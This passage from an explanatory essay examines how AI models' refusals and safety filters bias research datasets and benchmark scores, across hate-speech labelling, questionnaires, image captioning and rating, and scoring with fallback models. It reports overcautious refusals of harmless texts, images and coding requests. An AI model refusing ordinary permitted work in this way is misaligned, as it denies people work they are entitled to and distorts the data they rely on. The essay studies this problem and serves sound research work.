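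The paper does not calculate the effect on a final estimate, but a hypothetical example illustrates its possible size. If attacks on nationality make up 10% of a corpus and the model refuses 20% of all texts, a ratio of 1.63 means it refuses 32.6% of the nationality texts. Their share of the rewritten corpus then falls to 0.10 × 0.674 / 0.80, or 8.4%. A researcher using that corpus to study whom online hate targets would understate this category by about a sixth.

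For almost every model, an automatic classifier also gave refused texts higher average toxicity scores than their corpora as a whole. Toxicity scores are close to what many hate speech studies are designed to measure, so this is evidence that refusals follow the label. But the researchers had removed all neutral texts before the experiment. Their results show that models tend to refuse the more toxic of the toxic texts, but don't show how refusal rates compare between toxic and harmless texts, the comparison that matters most for a prevalence estimate.

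Length and grammatical complexity barely predicted refusals, so adjusting for them would remove little bias. The paper also concludes that swear words matter less than toxicity, partly because only about a fifth of the refused texts in HateXplain contained any. That share is hard to interpret without the refusal rates for texts with and without swear words. The paper also relied on a single model, Microsoft's Phi-4, to identify the groups each text targeted and to detect refusals, which included unnecessary moral advice. If Phi-4 made more mistakes for some groups, those mistakes could look like differences in refusal.

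Refusal rates also varied by language. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of the Spanish texts, while GPT-4o mini refused 0.44% of the Chinese ones. These corpora differ in content, so the researchers also translated HateXplain into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini rewrite it, and translated the results back. The refusal rate fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. Since the subject matter was roughly the same, this suggests that refusal depends on the form of a text as well as its meaning, although the imperfect translation may have softened some of the hate.

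Refusals of cybersecurity requests follow a similar pattern. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack, 34.3% of those about malware analysis and none about log analysis. Models refused 30.5% of requests containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. A study that used these models to process security reports could lose the technical descriptions of attacks and keep the routine logs. However, these figures come from requests for help, and a model might be more willing to classify a description of malware than to help analyse the malware.

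The same study shows how to separate the effect of one feature from the effects of others that accompany it. Requests that stated the user's authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the rest. Users might have mentioned authorisation more often when their requests were riskier, so the researchers removed the statements from those same requests. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which means that most of the gap came from the statements themselves. The paper also reports a 50% refusal rate when authorisation and offensive terms appeared together, but its percentages imply that only about ten requests had both.

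Even a low refusal rate is worth breaking down by content. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, the nine models edited Twitter posts and turned arguments from the web into posts. They refused between 0.07% and 1.11% of the arguments, and eight of the nine refused the Twitter posts more often. This suggests that the rougher content of the Twitter posts caused more refusals, although the two tasks also differed.

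The study did not measure how deleting the refusals affected its estimates of opinion, which run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Multiplying the refusal rate by an assumed difference in mean opinion between answered and refused posts gives a rough estimate of the effect. A large difference of 0.5 would change the mean opinion by less than 0.002 at the lowest refusal rate for Twitter posts (0.32%) and by 0.044 at gpt-oss-20b's rate of 8.89%. Deletion was therefore probably harmless for most of these models, but this is less certain for gpt-oss-20b.

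Some datasets no longer contain the information needed for such a check. *SynthDetoxM* (2025) paired toxic sentences in several languages with harmless versions written by models, and trained a separate classifier to remove refusals. A user who has only the finished pairs cannot tell which toxic sentences the models refused to rewrite.

Researchers who have kept every post can also train a classifier to predict refusal from the full text and give each post a refusal score. They then check whether, among answered posts with the same recorded features, those with high scores are more often hateful. If they are, the recorded features are not enough to make the refusals MAR, and the analysis should at least adjust for the score too. Finding no difference is less informative, because the refused posts may differ from the answered ones in ways that the score does not capture.

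### When missing answers look random

Some model outputs are missing for reasons unrelated to content. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) asked five models to simulate 1,000 students each answering a 44-item questionnaire about learning. Depending on the model, between 13.9% and 35.4% of the simulated students had at least one missing answer. The researchers concluded that the answers were missing completely at random (MCAR) and ran their main analyses on only the students with no missing answers.

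For four of the models, the pattern of missing answers supports this fairly well. Each prompt asked for ten students. The output often stopped partway through one student, leaving the rest of that batch missing, and the next batch began normally. This looks like a length limit or a formatting failure. If the cutoff depends only on how much text the model has already produced, it is unrelated to the value of the next answer.

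The conclusion is weaker for the fifth model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers describe its gaps as entirely unstructured and leave the cause open. But their counts rise almost steadily through the questionnaire, from 127 missing answers on the first question to 272 on the last, so position clearly mattered for this model too. A scattered pattern shows only that missing answers do not cluster in obvious places. A model that refused whenever it was about to give an extreme answer could also leave scattered gaps. One useful check is to compare the early answers of students whose later answers are missing with those of students who have complete records.

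Refusals followed a different pattern in another questionnaire study. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, gave Llama 3.1 8B a 100-item personality test, in its default state and with instructions to adopt a particular personality. In 15 default runs, it refused 37 of the 1,500 items. When told to score high on a trait, it refused none, so the missing answers were related to the experimental condition.

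The study treated refused items as missing and required at least 14 valid answers for each of six traits, so refusals of 2.5% of the items removed five of the 15 default profiles. All comparisons with the default state then relied on the remaining ten, which had few or no refusals. The researchers left out one default run at a time and found the same overall pattern, so no single remaining run accounted for the result. This check cannot show how the five lost profiles would have affected it.

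### Using a corpus that already has human labels

The most direct test is to run the tool on a corpus that people have already labelled. Refused posts then have human labels too, so the researcher can compare refusal rates for hateful and harmless posts with the same recorded features. If the rates differ, the labels lost to refusals are missing not at random (MNAR) given those features. The researcher can also measure the share of refused posts that are hateful, which cannot be calculated from the answered posts alone.

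The sample has to contain enough refusals. If a tool refuses 10% of hateful posts and 2% of harmless ones, a researcher who tests 50 of each can expect about five refusals for the hateful posts and one for the harmless posts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 300 of each, the expected counts are 30 and 6, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 12 percentage points. Selecting equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts is more efficient than drawing a random sample in which hateful posts are rare.

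Suitable datasets exist for topics other than hate speech. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) uses the BFRS dataset, in which human coders classified 28,731 incidents of political violence in Pakistan, including assassinations, riots and terrorist attacks. The study compared AI labels in 12 categories with the original human codes for a sample of 100 incidents. That is enough for a rough measure of agreement, but with only about eight incidents per category, it is too few to tell whether a model refuses to label assassinations more often than riots. Running the model on several thousand incidents would show this at little extra cost.

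The original newspaper articles for BFRS were unavailable, a common limitation of reused corpora, so the models received summaries written by the human coders. A short, factual summary may cause fewer refusals than an article that describes injuries in detail. The test corpus should therefore resemble the texts in the main study as closely as possible in both format and topic. Corpus labels can also be wrong, and BFRS has only one reference label per incident, so researchers cannot see where the coders might have disagreed.

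Few refusal rates are available for ordinary medical text. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* cites a test in which one model declined 102 of 250 neurosurgery exam questions and another declined none, and notes that such rates come almost exclusively from exam-style content. They may be a poor guide to refusals on clinical notes, which can describe overdoses, abuse or self-harm in plain terms. A hospital team would need to measure refusals on its own records, using a sample that clinicians have already coded.

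### Repeating each item

Running each text several times shows whether a refusal is a stable response to the text or partly due to chance. Buscemi and Proverbio (2024), in *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs LLaMA on Multilingual Sentiment Analysis*, did this with 20 short texts in ten languages. One text joked about eating at a restaurant where neighbourhood bullies hang out. Gemini Pro's safety filter blocked it in all ten Japanese runs, in none of the Chinese runs, and in some of the runs in the other languages. The filter blocked another text, about a waiter who shot someone, in almost every run.

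That version of Gemini is almost three years old, so the rates are of little use, but the example shows why one run per post can mislead. By chance, a single run would have recorded some of these texts as refused and others as answered. Chance refusals do no harm if they are equally common for all labels. The text about the waiter is a bigger problem. The researchers excluded blocked answers from the average ratings, so its rating was based on the few runs that got through and had a wide confidence interval.

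Repeated runs also provide evidence about whether refusals are MNAR. After ten runs, a researcher can group posts with the same recorded features by how often the model refused them. Suppose 10% of the posts it never refused are hateful, as are 25% of those it refused once or twice and 45% of those it refused more often but not every time. The refusals are then MNAR. Survey researchers use the same idea when they compare people who respond at once with people who respond only after several calls.

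Posts that the model refuses every time remain unlabelled. The trend suggests that they are even more likely to be hateful, but this is an extrapolation. It is also hard to be sure that the model would always refuse a given post. If a model has a chance $a$ of answering a post, the chance of $k$ refusals in a row is $(1-a)^k$. After ten straight refusals, the 95% upper limit on $a$ is still 26%, and after thirty it is about 10%. The runs should use the same model version, and the sampling settings must allow some randomness, since otherwise the model may return the same output each time.

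Some studies already have the data for this test. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* generated 15 edited versions of each text with each model, using three prompts five times each. Counting refusals by text would show whether they were spread thinly across the corpus, which would leave most posts with usable versions after the refusals were deleted, or concentrated in a few posts that the models nearly always refused. Those posts would disappear from the dataset entirely.

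### Running several models on the same items

When one model refuses a post, another may label it, and the second model's labels give a first estimate of how the refused posts differ from the answered ones. Suppose a second model labels all 1,000 posts in the earlier example and marks 140 of the 200 refused ones as hateful. That would be strong evidence for the MNAR column of the table if both models use the label in the same way. The 800 posts that both models labelled provide a check. If the second model marks 30% of them as hateful and the first marks 20%, part of the apparent difference between refused and answered posts comes from the second model's lower threshold for hate.

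A model's general reputation for caution is a poor guide to choosing the second model. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Mixtral had the lowest refusal rate of all the models on the ParaDetox corpus and the highest on HateXplain. A small pilot on the study's own texts is more reliable. All models should receive the same posts, because differences in their refusal rates may otherwise reflect differences in content. For example, Campbell and colleagues report refusal rates of 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, but readers would need the rates on a shared set of requests to know how much of this gap is due to the models.

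This test fails for posts that every model refuses, which may be the most severe. It can also give false reassurance if the models share the same errors.

### Labels pushed towards neutral

*A bias towards neutrality?* (Rogers and Zhang, 2025) reports high agreement between models, but the models disagreed with human experts. The study used more than 14,000 posts about Russia's war in Ukraine from the Chinese platform Weibo. In earlier work, the researchers had asked GPT-3.5 to classify the posts as pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian or neutral, and it labelled most of them neutral. After close reading with subject experts, the researchers reclassified many of the neutral posts as pro-Russian, which became the largest category.

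Rogers and Zhang then gave the same posts and prompt to Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 and Falcon 7B. All four labelled most posts neutral. The resulting data have no missing values and no refusals to detect, but the platform now appears mostly neutral, where the main finding had been that it spreads Russian positions.

Wrongly labelling posts neutral can bias a measured share more than refusing to label them. Suppose 60 of 100 posts are pro-Russian. If a model refuses 24 of them and labels the rest correctly, the measured share is 36 out of 76, or 47%. If it labels those 24 posts neutral instead, the measured share is 36 out of 100. The error is 24 points rather than 13 because the mislabelled posts stay in the denominator. They also inflate the neutral category.

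The evidence that safety training caused these labels is weak. The researchers ranked the four models by how often they had refused questions that invited stereotypes, such as those beginning "why are older men". Ranking the models by their share of neutral labels gave the same order, with Llama first and Falcon last. Two rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24, so the agreement is suggestive. But the shares of neutral labels differed only slightly, although the refusal rates differed greatly. Falcon often completed offensive stereotypes, yet it labelled nearly as many posts neutral as the other models did.

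The prompt is another possible explanation for the neutral labels. It defined neutral posts as those that give factual updates without assigning blame, and its examples of pro-Russian language were insults such as "UkNazi". One post reported that Hungary had refused to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy. The experts labelled it pro-Russian because it fitted a wider narrative against Western sanctions, but neutral is defensible under the prompt's definition. The models also did not avoid political labels altogether, since all four classified a post about Russians' trust in Putin as pro-Russian. The prompt had no "cannot tell" option, so the models may have labelled uncertain cases as neutral.

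A human-labelled corpus can help separate these explanations. The researcher counts how often the model labels a text neutral when human annotators found a clear position, and compares this rate for sensitive topics and for mundane ones that are equally hard to classify, such as disputes over a football transfer. Similar rates would suggest that the model has trouble with subtle opinions in general. A much higher rate for sensitive topics would point to safety training, particularly if the rate is lower in a version of the same model without that training. Adding a "cannot tell" option to the prompt shows how many of the neutral labels were abstentions.

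## Image captioning and image rating

A picture usually passes through several programs before it has a caption, and each can remove the picture or weaken the description. Users of the finished dataset see only the pictures and captions that remain.

### Where a captioning pipeline loses images

*CapRL* (2025) removed violent and pornographic images from its caption dataset, CapRL-5M, before any model captioned them. This filtering is not itself a refusal, but it makes later refusal rates look low, because the captioning model never receives the images it would be most likely to refuse.

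The first safety filter in the pipeline checks the input image, and researchers cannot always switch it off. In *Bridging vision language model (VLM) evaluation gaps* (2025), the researchers could adjust Gemini's text filters, but changing its image filters required a higher-tier account. The filters left 2% of the tasks unanswered, even though the study used only standard computer vision images.

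Even if no filter blocks an image, the model itself may return an apology instead of a caption. *Speaking images. A novel framework for the automated self-description of artworks* (2025) used a Llama model to describe artworks in the first person, and the model sometimes declined, apparently because it detected violence in the picture. The paper attributes this to Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's separate safety classifier, but that classifier labels content as safe or unsafe, so a written apology more likely came from the model. Another output was an apology for being unable to describe an artwork that does not exist, which is closer to an abstention than to a safety refusal.

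A second filter may check the caption. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on its image generator, describes removing unsafe and violent images, captioning the rest with Gemini models, and then filtering out unsafe captions. A filter that checks only the caption is more likely to delete an accurate description of a battle scene than a vague one, so it can favour vague captions. *Institutional Books* (2026), which captioned illustrations from digitised books, tested ready-made safety classifiers on the captions and suggests that historical collections may need their own tools.

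Finally, a clean-up script often deletes captions that contain an apology. This removes the model's refusals and, with them, the evidence that it refused.

Published counts of these losses are hard to find. Singla, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *From Pixels to Prose*, used Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision to write more than 16 million captions for a dataset called PixelProse. They list Gemini's blocking of images and responses among their safeguards but do not report how many images it blocked. They captioned about 9.1 million of the 12.4 million images in one source, but the paper does not show how many of the other 3.3 million Gemini blocked and how many it never received. *StableSemantics* (2024) reports that about 4.6% of 235,000 prompts for image generators were lost for safety reasons when a language model rewrote them as ordinary captions. Because that model was processing text, the figure is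 a poor guide to how many photographs a captioning model would refuse.

### Captions that leave something out

A researcher can count the empty rows left by missing captions and try to fill them, but a caption that omits the sensitive part looks complete. If the caption of a war photograph leaves out a dead soldier, a researcher who searches the captions for images of death will miss the picture and count it as harmless. An image generator learns nothing from a picture without a caption, but training it on a bloody picture whose caption does not mention blood can teach it to add blood that users did not request.

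An automatic classifier flagged 0.13% of Gemini's captions in the PixelProse dataset as toxic, compared with 0.75% of the texts that originally accompanied the images. Singla and colleagues present this as an improvement in safety, but some of the difference could come from Gemini leaving out offensive content in the images. Some could also come from web text that insults people in ordinary pictures. The researchers included the original text in a random share of the prompts, which makes it possible to check for omissions. Among images whose original text mentions blood or nudity, a researcher could compare how often Gemini's captions mention it when the prompt included that text and when it didn't.

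Captions also lose details for reasons unrelated to safety, so a study of safety omissions needs a baseline. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Polytropos*, had five models describe museum objects, then gave each description to an image generator and compared the result with the original photograph. They also had descriptions by museum curators for 230 objects. About 33% of the curators' texts pointed to a particular object, compared with 8% to 13% of the models' texts. The models tended to describe the type of object instead.

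This method cannot easily measure safety omissions, because the image generator also refuses some descriptions. Jiang and colleagues tried to limit these refusals by screening the catalogue records for words associated with nudity and violence. The generator still refused 49 of the 1,870 model-written descriptions, though none of the 230 written by curators. A simpler approach is to have people list what they can see in a sample of images, then compare how often the captions mention sensitive details, such as a wound, and equally prominent harmless ones, such as a hat.

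Even a dataset with a caption for every image can treat sensitive images differently. *SPA-VL* (2024), a dataset for training vision models to respond safely, used the original web caption wherever Gemini filtered the image. Web captions tend to be short, averaging 19 words in PixelProse compared with 106 for Gemini's. The images that matter most for safety may therefore have the least detailed descriptions.

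### The pictures that two models would not rate

*Visual Affect Analysis* is unusually informative about blocked images because people had already rated every picture. It tested models on 692 pictures from the International Affective Picture System (IAPS), 504 from the Nencki Affective Picture System (NAPS) and 480 AI-generated pictures from the LAI-GAI library. Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked 58 pictures from IAPS, 15 from NAPS and 15 from LAI-GAI, which is 5.3% of all the pictures. GPT-4.1 blocked 34, all from IAPS.

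The study reports the number of pictures for each emotion before and after the blocked pictures were removed, but not the number blocked for each emotion. Subtraction gives the following counts of blocked pictures for IAPS.

| Emotion that viewers rated highest | Pictures | Blocked by GPT-4.1 | Blocked by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 61 | 21 | 19 |
| Disgust | 67 | 1 | 16 |
| Sadness | 103 | 0 | 11 |
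| Happiness | 372 | 12 | 10 |
| Anger | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Fear | 67 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 692 | 34 | 58 |

GPT-4.1 blocked a third of the surprise pictures and almost none of the disgusting, sad or frightening ones, which fits a filter for nudity and sex. Gemini also blocked gore, and it blocked 39 of the 187 disgust pictures (21%) across the three sets. But it blocked fewer surprise and happiness pictures than GPT-4.1, so it must have accepted at least four pictures that GPT-4.1 rejected.

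In picture sets like IAPS, erotic scenes and mutilated bodies typically receive some of the highest ratings for arousal, meaning how stirred up viewers feel. On valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, mutilation rates near the bottom, while erotic scenes tend to rate much higher. Blocking both kinds therefore removes the top of the arousal scale and part of the bottom of the valence scale. The study does not report ratings for the blocked pictures and describes the remaining ones only as "likely less intense", which researchers with access to the IAPS ratings could check.

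### How losing the extremes changes a correlation

Studies of image rating often report the correlation between a model's ratings and those of human viewers. Suppose viewers rate the arousal of ten pictures: two at 3 points, two at 4, two at 5, two at 6 and two at 8. In each pair, the model rates one picture a point too low and the other a point too high. When a model's errors are unrelated to the viewers' ratings, as here, the correlation is

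$$r = \sqrt{\frac{V}{V+E}}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the viewers' ratings and $E$ is the variance of the model's errors. With $V = 2.96$ and $E = 1$, the correlation is 0.86. If a filter blocks the two pictures rated 8, $V$ falls to 1.25 and the correlation drops to 0.75. The model's errors are the same size as before, but there is less variation in the ratings for it to follow. Statisticians call this restriction of range.

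Removing extremes can also raise a correlation. Suppose the model rates the two extreme pictures 4 and 6 instead of 7 and 9.

| | Model rates the extremes 7 and 9 | Model rates the extremes 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all ten pictures | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Correlation without the two extremes | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Psychologists have a standard correction for restriction of range. If $u$ is the standard deviation of the viewers' ratings in the full set divided by that in the restricted set, the corrected correlation is

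$$r_c = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1+r^2(u^2-1)}}$$

Here $u$ is 1.54, so the correction raises 0.75 to 0.86 in both columns, which is right in the first and far too high in the second. The formula assumes that the model would rate the blocked pictures about as well as the others, and the remaining ratings cannot show whether this is true.

Both patterns appear in *Visual Affect Analysis*. Four open models rated every picture, and the researchers then recalculated their correlations without the pictures that Gemini had blocked.

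| Model | Disgust, IAPS | Arousal, NAPS | Surprise, IAPS | Arousal, LAI-GAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.77 → 0.73 | 0.52 → 0.47 | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.42 → 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 → 0.78 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 0.33 → 0.42 | 0.32 → 0.35 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.74 → 0.69 | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.43 → 0.42 | 0.56 → 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.78 → 0.74 | 0.08 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.54 |

The disgust correlations fell for all four models, even though their average errors also fell slightly (from 1.23 to 1.15 points for InternVL). Restriction of range explains this well, since the models were no less accurate on the remaining pictures. The arousal correlations in NAPS also fell, by up to 0.05, after only 15 pictures were lost.

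The surprise correlations rose for three of the four models, which suggests that the models had misjudged some of the blocked pictures. One likely example discussed in the study is a picture of two nude men that viewers rated as highly surprising, perhaps because the scale had no label for sexual arousal. In LAI-GAI, the arousal correlations rose slightly for all four models. The direction of the change therefore depends on the emotion and the picture set, so researchers cannot assume that filtering makes a model look worse.

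### Comparing models on the same pictures

The blocked pictures also affected the comparison between models. At naming the main emotion in IAPS pictures, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest F1 score of the eleven models without explicit reasoning, 66.9, while Qwen 2.5 72B scored 65.3. But Qwen had rated all 692 pictures and Gemini only 634. On those 634, Qwen scored 68.2 and its smaller 7B version 67.9, so Gemini dropped to third. The researchers note that ranks changed in this way only between statistically tied models, and the 95% interval for Gemini's score, 63.4 to 70.5, supports this.

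The effect was larger on the comparison with a newer model. Gemini 3 Flash, which blocked nothing, scored 68.5 on all the IAPS pictures, only 1.6 points above its predecessor's published score. On the 634 pictures that both models rated, it scored 71.8, which was 4.9 points above the older model. The older model had skipped many surprise pictures, which were hard for all the models to classify, so the published scores understated the improvement by about two thirds.

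### Earlier refusals and what has changed

In 2023, pictures of people were a common cause of refusals. In *An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's first widely available vision model on questions about everyday photographs. The model refused 10 of 20 questions containing words related to gender, 4 of 11 with words related to race and 4 of 25 with words related to age. Eight of the ten refused gender questions asked directly for someone's gender, and the researchers expected those refusals. Others were harder to explain. The model refused to say which side of a photo "the male person" was on, but it answered a similar question about a "female pedestrian". The rates are rough because there were so few questions, but the examples show that a question's wording could determine which people a dataset described.

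*VIEScore* (Ku, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used vision models to score AI-generated images, partly on how natural they looked. GPT-4V refused to score images that resembled real people or photographs, and the researchers found these refusals by keyword and dropped them. The dropped images were probably among the most realistic, so this may have removed the highest naturalness scores, especially for image generators that were good at realistic people.

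For a competition on persuasion in memes, *BCAmirs at SemEval-2024 Task 4* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write captions, with a second prompt if the first failed. When both failed, for fewer than 10 memes in 1,000, the captions came from a smaller model, LLaVA. So few replacements can hardly have changed the overall result. The second prompt is a greater concern because it gave "smear" and "name calling" as examples of persuasion techniques, both of which were labels the final classifier had to predict. Captions for the memes that GPT-4 first declined may therefore have contained hints that other captions lacked.

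Image filters have since become less strict, at least for some models. *Visual Affect Analysis* tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash in March 2026, and none of them blocked any pictures, including the nudes in IAPS. However, the models were asked for only a single word or number. A model that will rate a picture of a corpse for disgust may still refuse to describe the injuries, or leave them out. Datasets built with older filters also still have gaps. PixelProse lacks whatever Gemini 1.0 blocked, and a model trained on it today inherits those gaps.

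## Scoring a model that refuses some of the test questions

When a model refuses a test question, the evaluator has no answer to mark and must decide how the refusal affects the score. The evaluator has four reasonable choices, which can give the same model very different scores.

### Four possible scores

Let $S$ be 1 if the tested model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For a refused question, $S$ is the unseen score the model would have received if it had answered. As before, $R$ is 1 if the model answered and 0 if it refused. Let $F$ be the score of the fallback, a second model that answers the questions the first one refuses.

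| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Answered-only accuracy | $E[S \mid R=1]$ | How often the model is right when it answers |
| Accuracy with refusals as failures | $E[RS]$ | How often a user who has only this model gets a correct answer |
| Accuracy with a fallback | $E[RS + (1-R)F]$ | How often a user of the two models together gets a correct answer |
| Counterfactual accuracy | $E[S]$ | How often the model would be right if it never refused |

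Accuracy with refusals as failures is answered-only accuracy multiplied by coverage. A model that answers half the questions and gets 80% of those right scores 40%. Counterfactual accuracy also depends on answers that nobody has seen:

$$E[S] = P(R=1)\,E[S \mid R=1] + P(R=0)\,E[S \mid R=0]$$

If a model had answered every test question, its accuracy would be at least as high as its score with refusals counted as failures. That accuracy would equal its accuracy on the questions it did answer only if the model would have done equally well on the ones it refused.

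The right accuracy measure depends on the decision. A hospital choosing a model needs the accuracy with refusals counted as failures, or the accuracy with a fallback if it plans to set one up. Someone who wants to know what a person could do with the model after getting around its filter needs the counterfactual accuracy. A user deciding how far to trust an answer the model has already given needs the answered-only accuracy.

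Many studies do not say how they scored refusals. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) adapted the methods of seven academic studies of how persuasive AI models are. Five did not mention refusals, and one counted refusals as failed generations. The paper itself scores a refusal as zero, which measures the model as deployed. It then repeats its analysis without refusals to show how the model performs when it does the task.

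There is a good argument for counting refusals as failures in an exam. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, marks every non-answer as incorrect so that all models are scored on the same number of questions and none can improve its accuracy by skipping difficult ones. This reasoning applies less well to filter blocks, which may have nothing to do with difficulty. Eisner (2026), in *EnigmaForge*, objects that a benchmark scored this way partly measures which models get past their own filters. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different quantities. If an evaluator publishes the number of refusals, readers can calculate the score with refusals counted as failures or excluded.

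### A worked example from SRE Bench

SRE Bench tests software reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form. According to DAPLab's *SRE Bench*, experts wrote 19 private programs and combined them with 44 techniques that obstruct analysis to produce 262 versions to solve. Attackers do this work as well as security analysts, so it is likely to trigger a cybersecurity filter.

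*Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the benchmarking company Vals AI, gives results for an Anthropic model released that September. Vals AI ran it with two other Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, as fallbacks. A fallback was involved in 195 of the 262 tasks (74.4%). The score was 22.90% (60 tasks solved), or 10.69% (28 tasks) when Vals AI counted those 195 tasks as failures. The models therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks that didn't involve a fallback (41.8%) and 32 of the 195 that did (16.4%).

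| Score | Tasks solved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answered-only | 28 of 67 | 41.8% |
| Refusals as failures | 28 of 262 | 10.7% |
| With a fallback | 60 of 262 | 22.9% |
| Counterfactual | 28 to 223 of 262 | 10.7% to 85.1% |

The last row covers every possibility from Fable 5.1 failing all 195 fallback-assisted tasks to solving all of them. That range is too wide to be useful, but the scores alone can't narrow it.

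The 41.8% score is higher than the best result DAPLab lists, where the leading model fully solved 31.5% of the programs. But it may overstate the model's real ability, because the 67 tasks that never triggered the filter may be easier than the rest. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval also runs from about 30% to 54%, and the true uncertainty is larger because many tasks are versions of the same program.

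The combined system solved 32 of the 195 fallback-assisted tasks, or 16.4%. Either these tasks were harder or the fallback models were weaker. Running Opus 5 alone on all 262 tasks would help show which. If it also did much better on the 67 tasks without fallback than on the 195, the 67 are probably easier.

A fallback-assisted task may also include Fable 5.1's own work, because an agent can send many requests while analysing one program and the filter may divert only a few. Fable 5.1 may have done most of the work on some of the 32 solved tasks. The 10.7% figure is right for a user whose work stops at the first refusal, but it may understate the model's contribution to the combined system.

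The choice of score matters much less on benchmarks with few refusals. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests command-line work, and 23 of its 267 tasks involved a fallback. The score was 85.0% with the fallback and 79.0% when those tasks were counted as failures, which implies 86.5% on the other tasks. On Legal Research Bench, the two published scores were 55.3% and 54.3%.

### The Claude Fable 5 evaluations of June 2026

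Evaluators had first met this problem three months earlier, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm that tested Fable 5 before release, describes it as the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with added safeguards. Mythos 5 was not publicly available, so independent evaluators could not measure the model without those safeguards.

According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's filter checked every prompt and flagged those about biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged prompt went automatically to Claude Opus 4.8. In the API, which most evaluators used, a flagged prompt produced a refusal. The evaluator could then turn on a fallback to Opus 4.8 or count the task as a failure.

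Artificial Analysis used the fallback and published a single blended score. Fable 5 came first on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, with 64.9. About 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, involved a fallback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many subjects, 9% of the tasks did, and the blended score of 53% was just over seven points above Opus 4.8's.

If Opus 4.8 answered the diverted questions about as well as it answered the whole test, it contributed around four of the 53 points in the blended score. Counting refusals as failures, Fable 5 would then have scored about 49% and still been ahead. If Opus 4.8 answered all the diverted questions correctly, Fable 5 would have scored 44% and fallen behind. Fable 5 would probably still have led with refusals counted as failures, but the blended score alone isn't enough to confirm this.

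Vals AI also used Opus 4.8 as a fallback, but published a second set of scores that counted refusals as failures. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA, MMLU Pro and MMMU as the benchmarks most affected. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and ranked second. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th.

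These two numbers put bounds on the answered-only accuracy. Their difference, 37.6 points, is the share of questions that involved a fallback and ended in a correct answer. Another 6.8% of questions ended in a wrong answer, with or without a fallback. Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% (55.56 of every 62.38), if all of those wrong answers were its own, and 100%, if none were. The fall to 94th place reflects how often the filter was triggered and is almost no evidence that Fable 5 was bad at science.

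The overall Vals Index barely showed this effect, falling from 75.14% to 74.92%. A composite score can stay nearly the same while the score for one subject drops sharply, so evaluators should report refusals for each benchmark and, where possible, each topic.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, compared models on two sets of tasks. On tasks that Fable 5 completed without a fallback, it passed 22.8%, close to GPT-5.5 at 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8 at 15.8%. On the composite set, which included tasks where Opus 4.8 had contributed, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. Comparing the models on the tasks that Fable 5 completed itself is a good design because differences in scores cannot then come from differences in tasks, but it only shows how the models compare on tasks that the filter allowed.

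The published figures are slightly inconsistent. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, and that the pass rate was 17.6% on diverted tasks and 22.8% on the others. Together, these give an overall pass rate of 21.0%, not the published 22.0%. The figures may cover slightly different sets of tasks, which is easy to overlook unless each pass rate is reported with its number of tasks.

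When a fallback model answers the refused questions, the score can also change even though the tested model has not. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after its launch and later rereleased it with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often and sent them to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's score on APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering benchmark, fell by about ten points to 54.8%, still above Opus 4.8's 45.3%. A reader who saw only Fable 5's scores before and after the rerelease might conclude that the model had become worse at programming.

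Refusals still complicate scoring. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for the model released in November 2026, says that many flagged cybersecurity and biology queries go to less capable models. Any score for the model on these subjects needs to be reported with the test date, the fallback setting and the number of diverted tasks.

### Comparing models on the same questions

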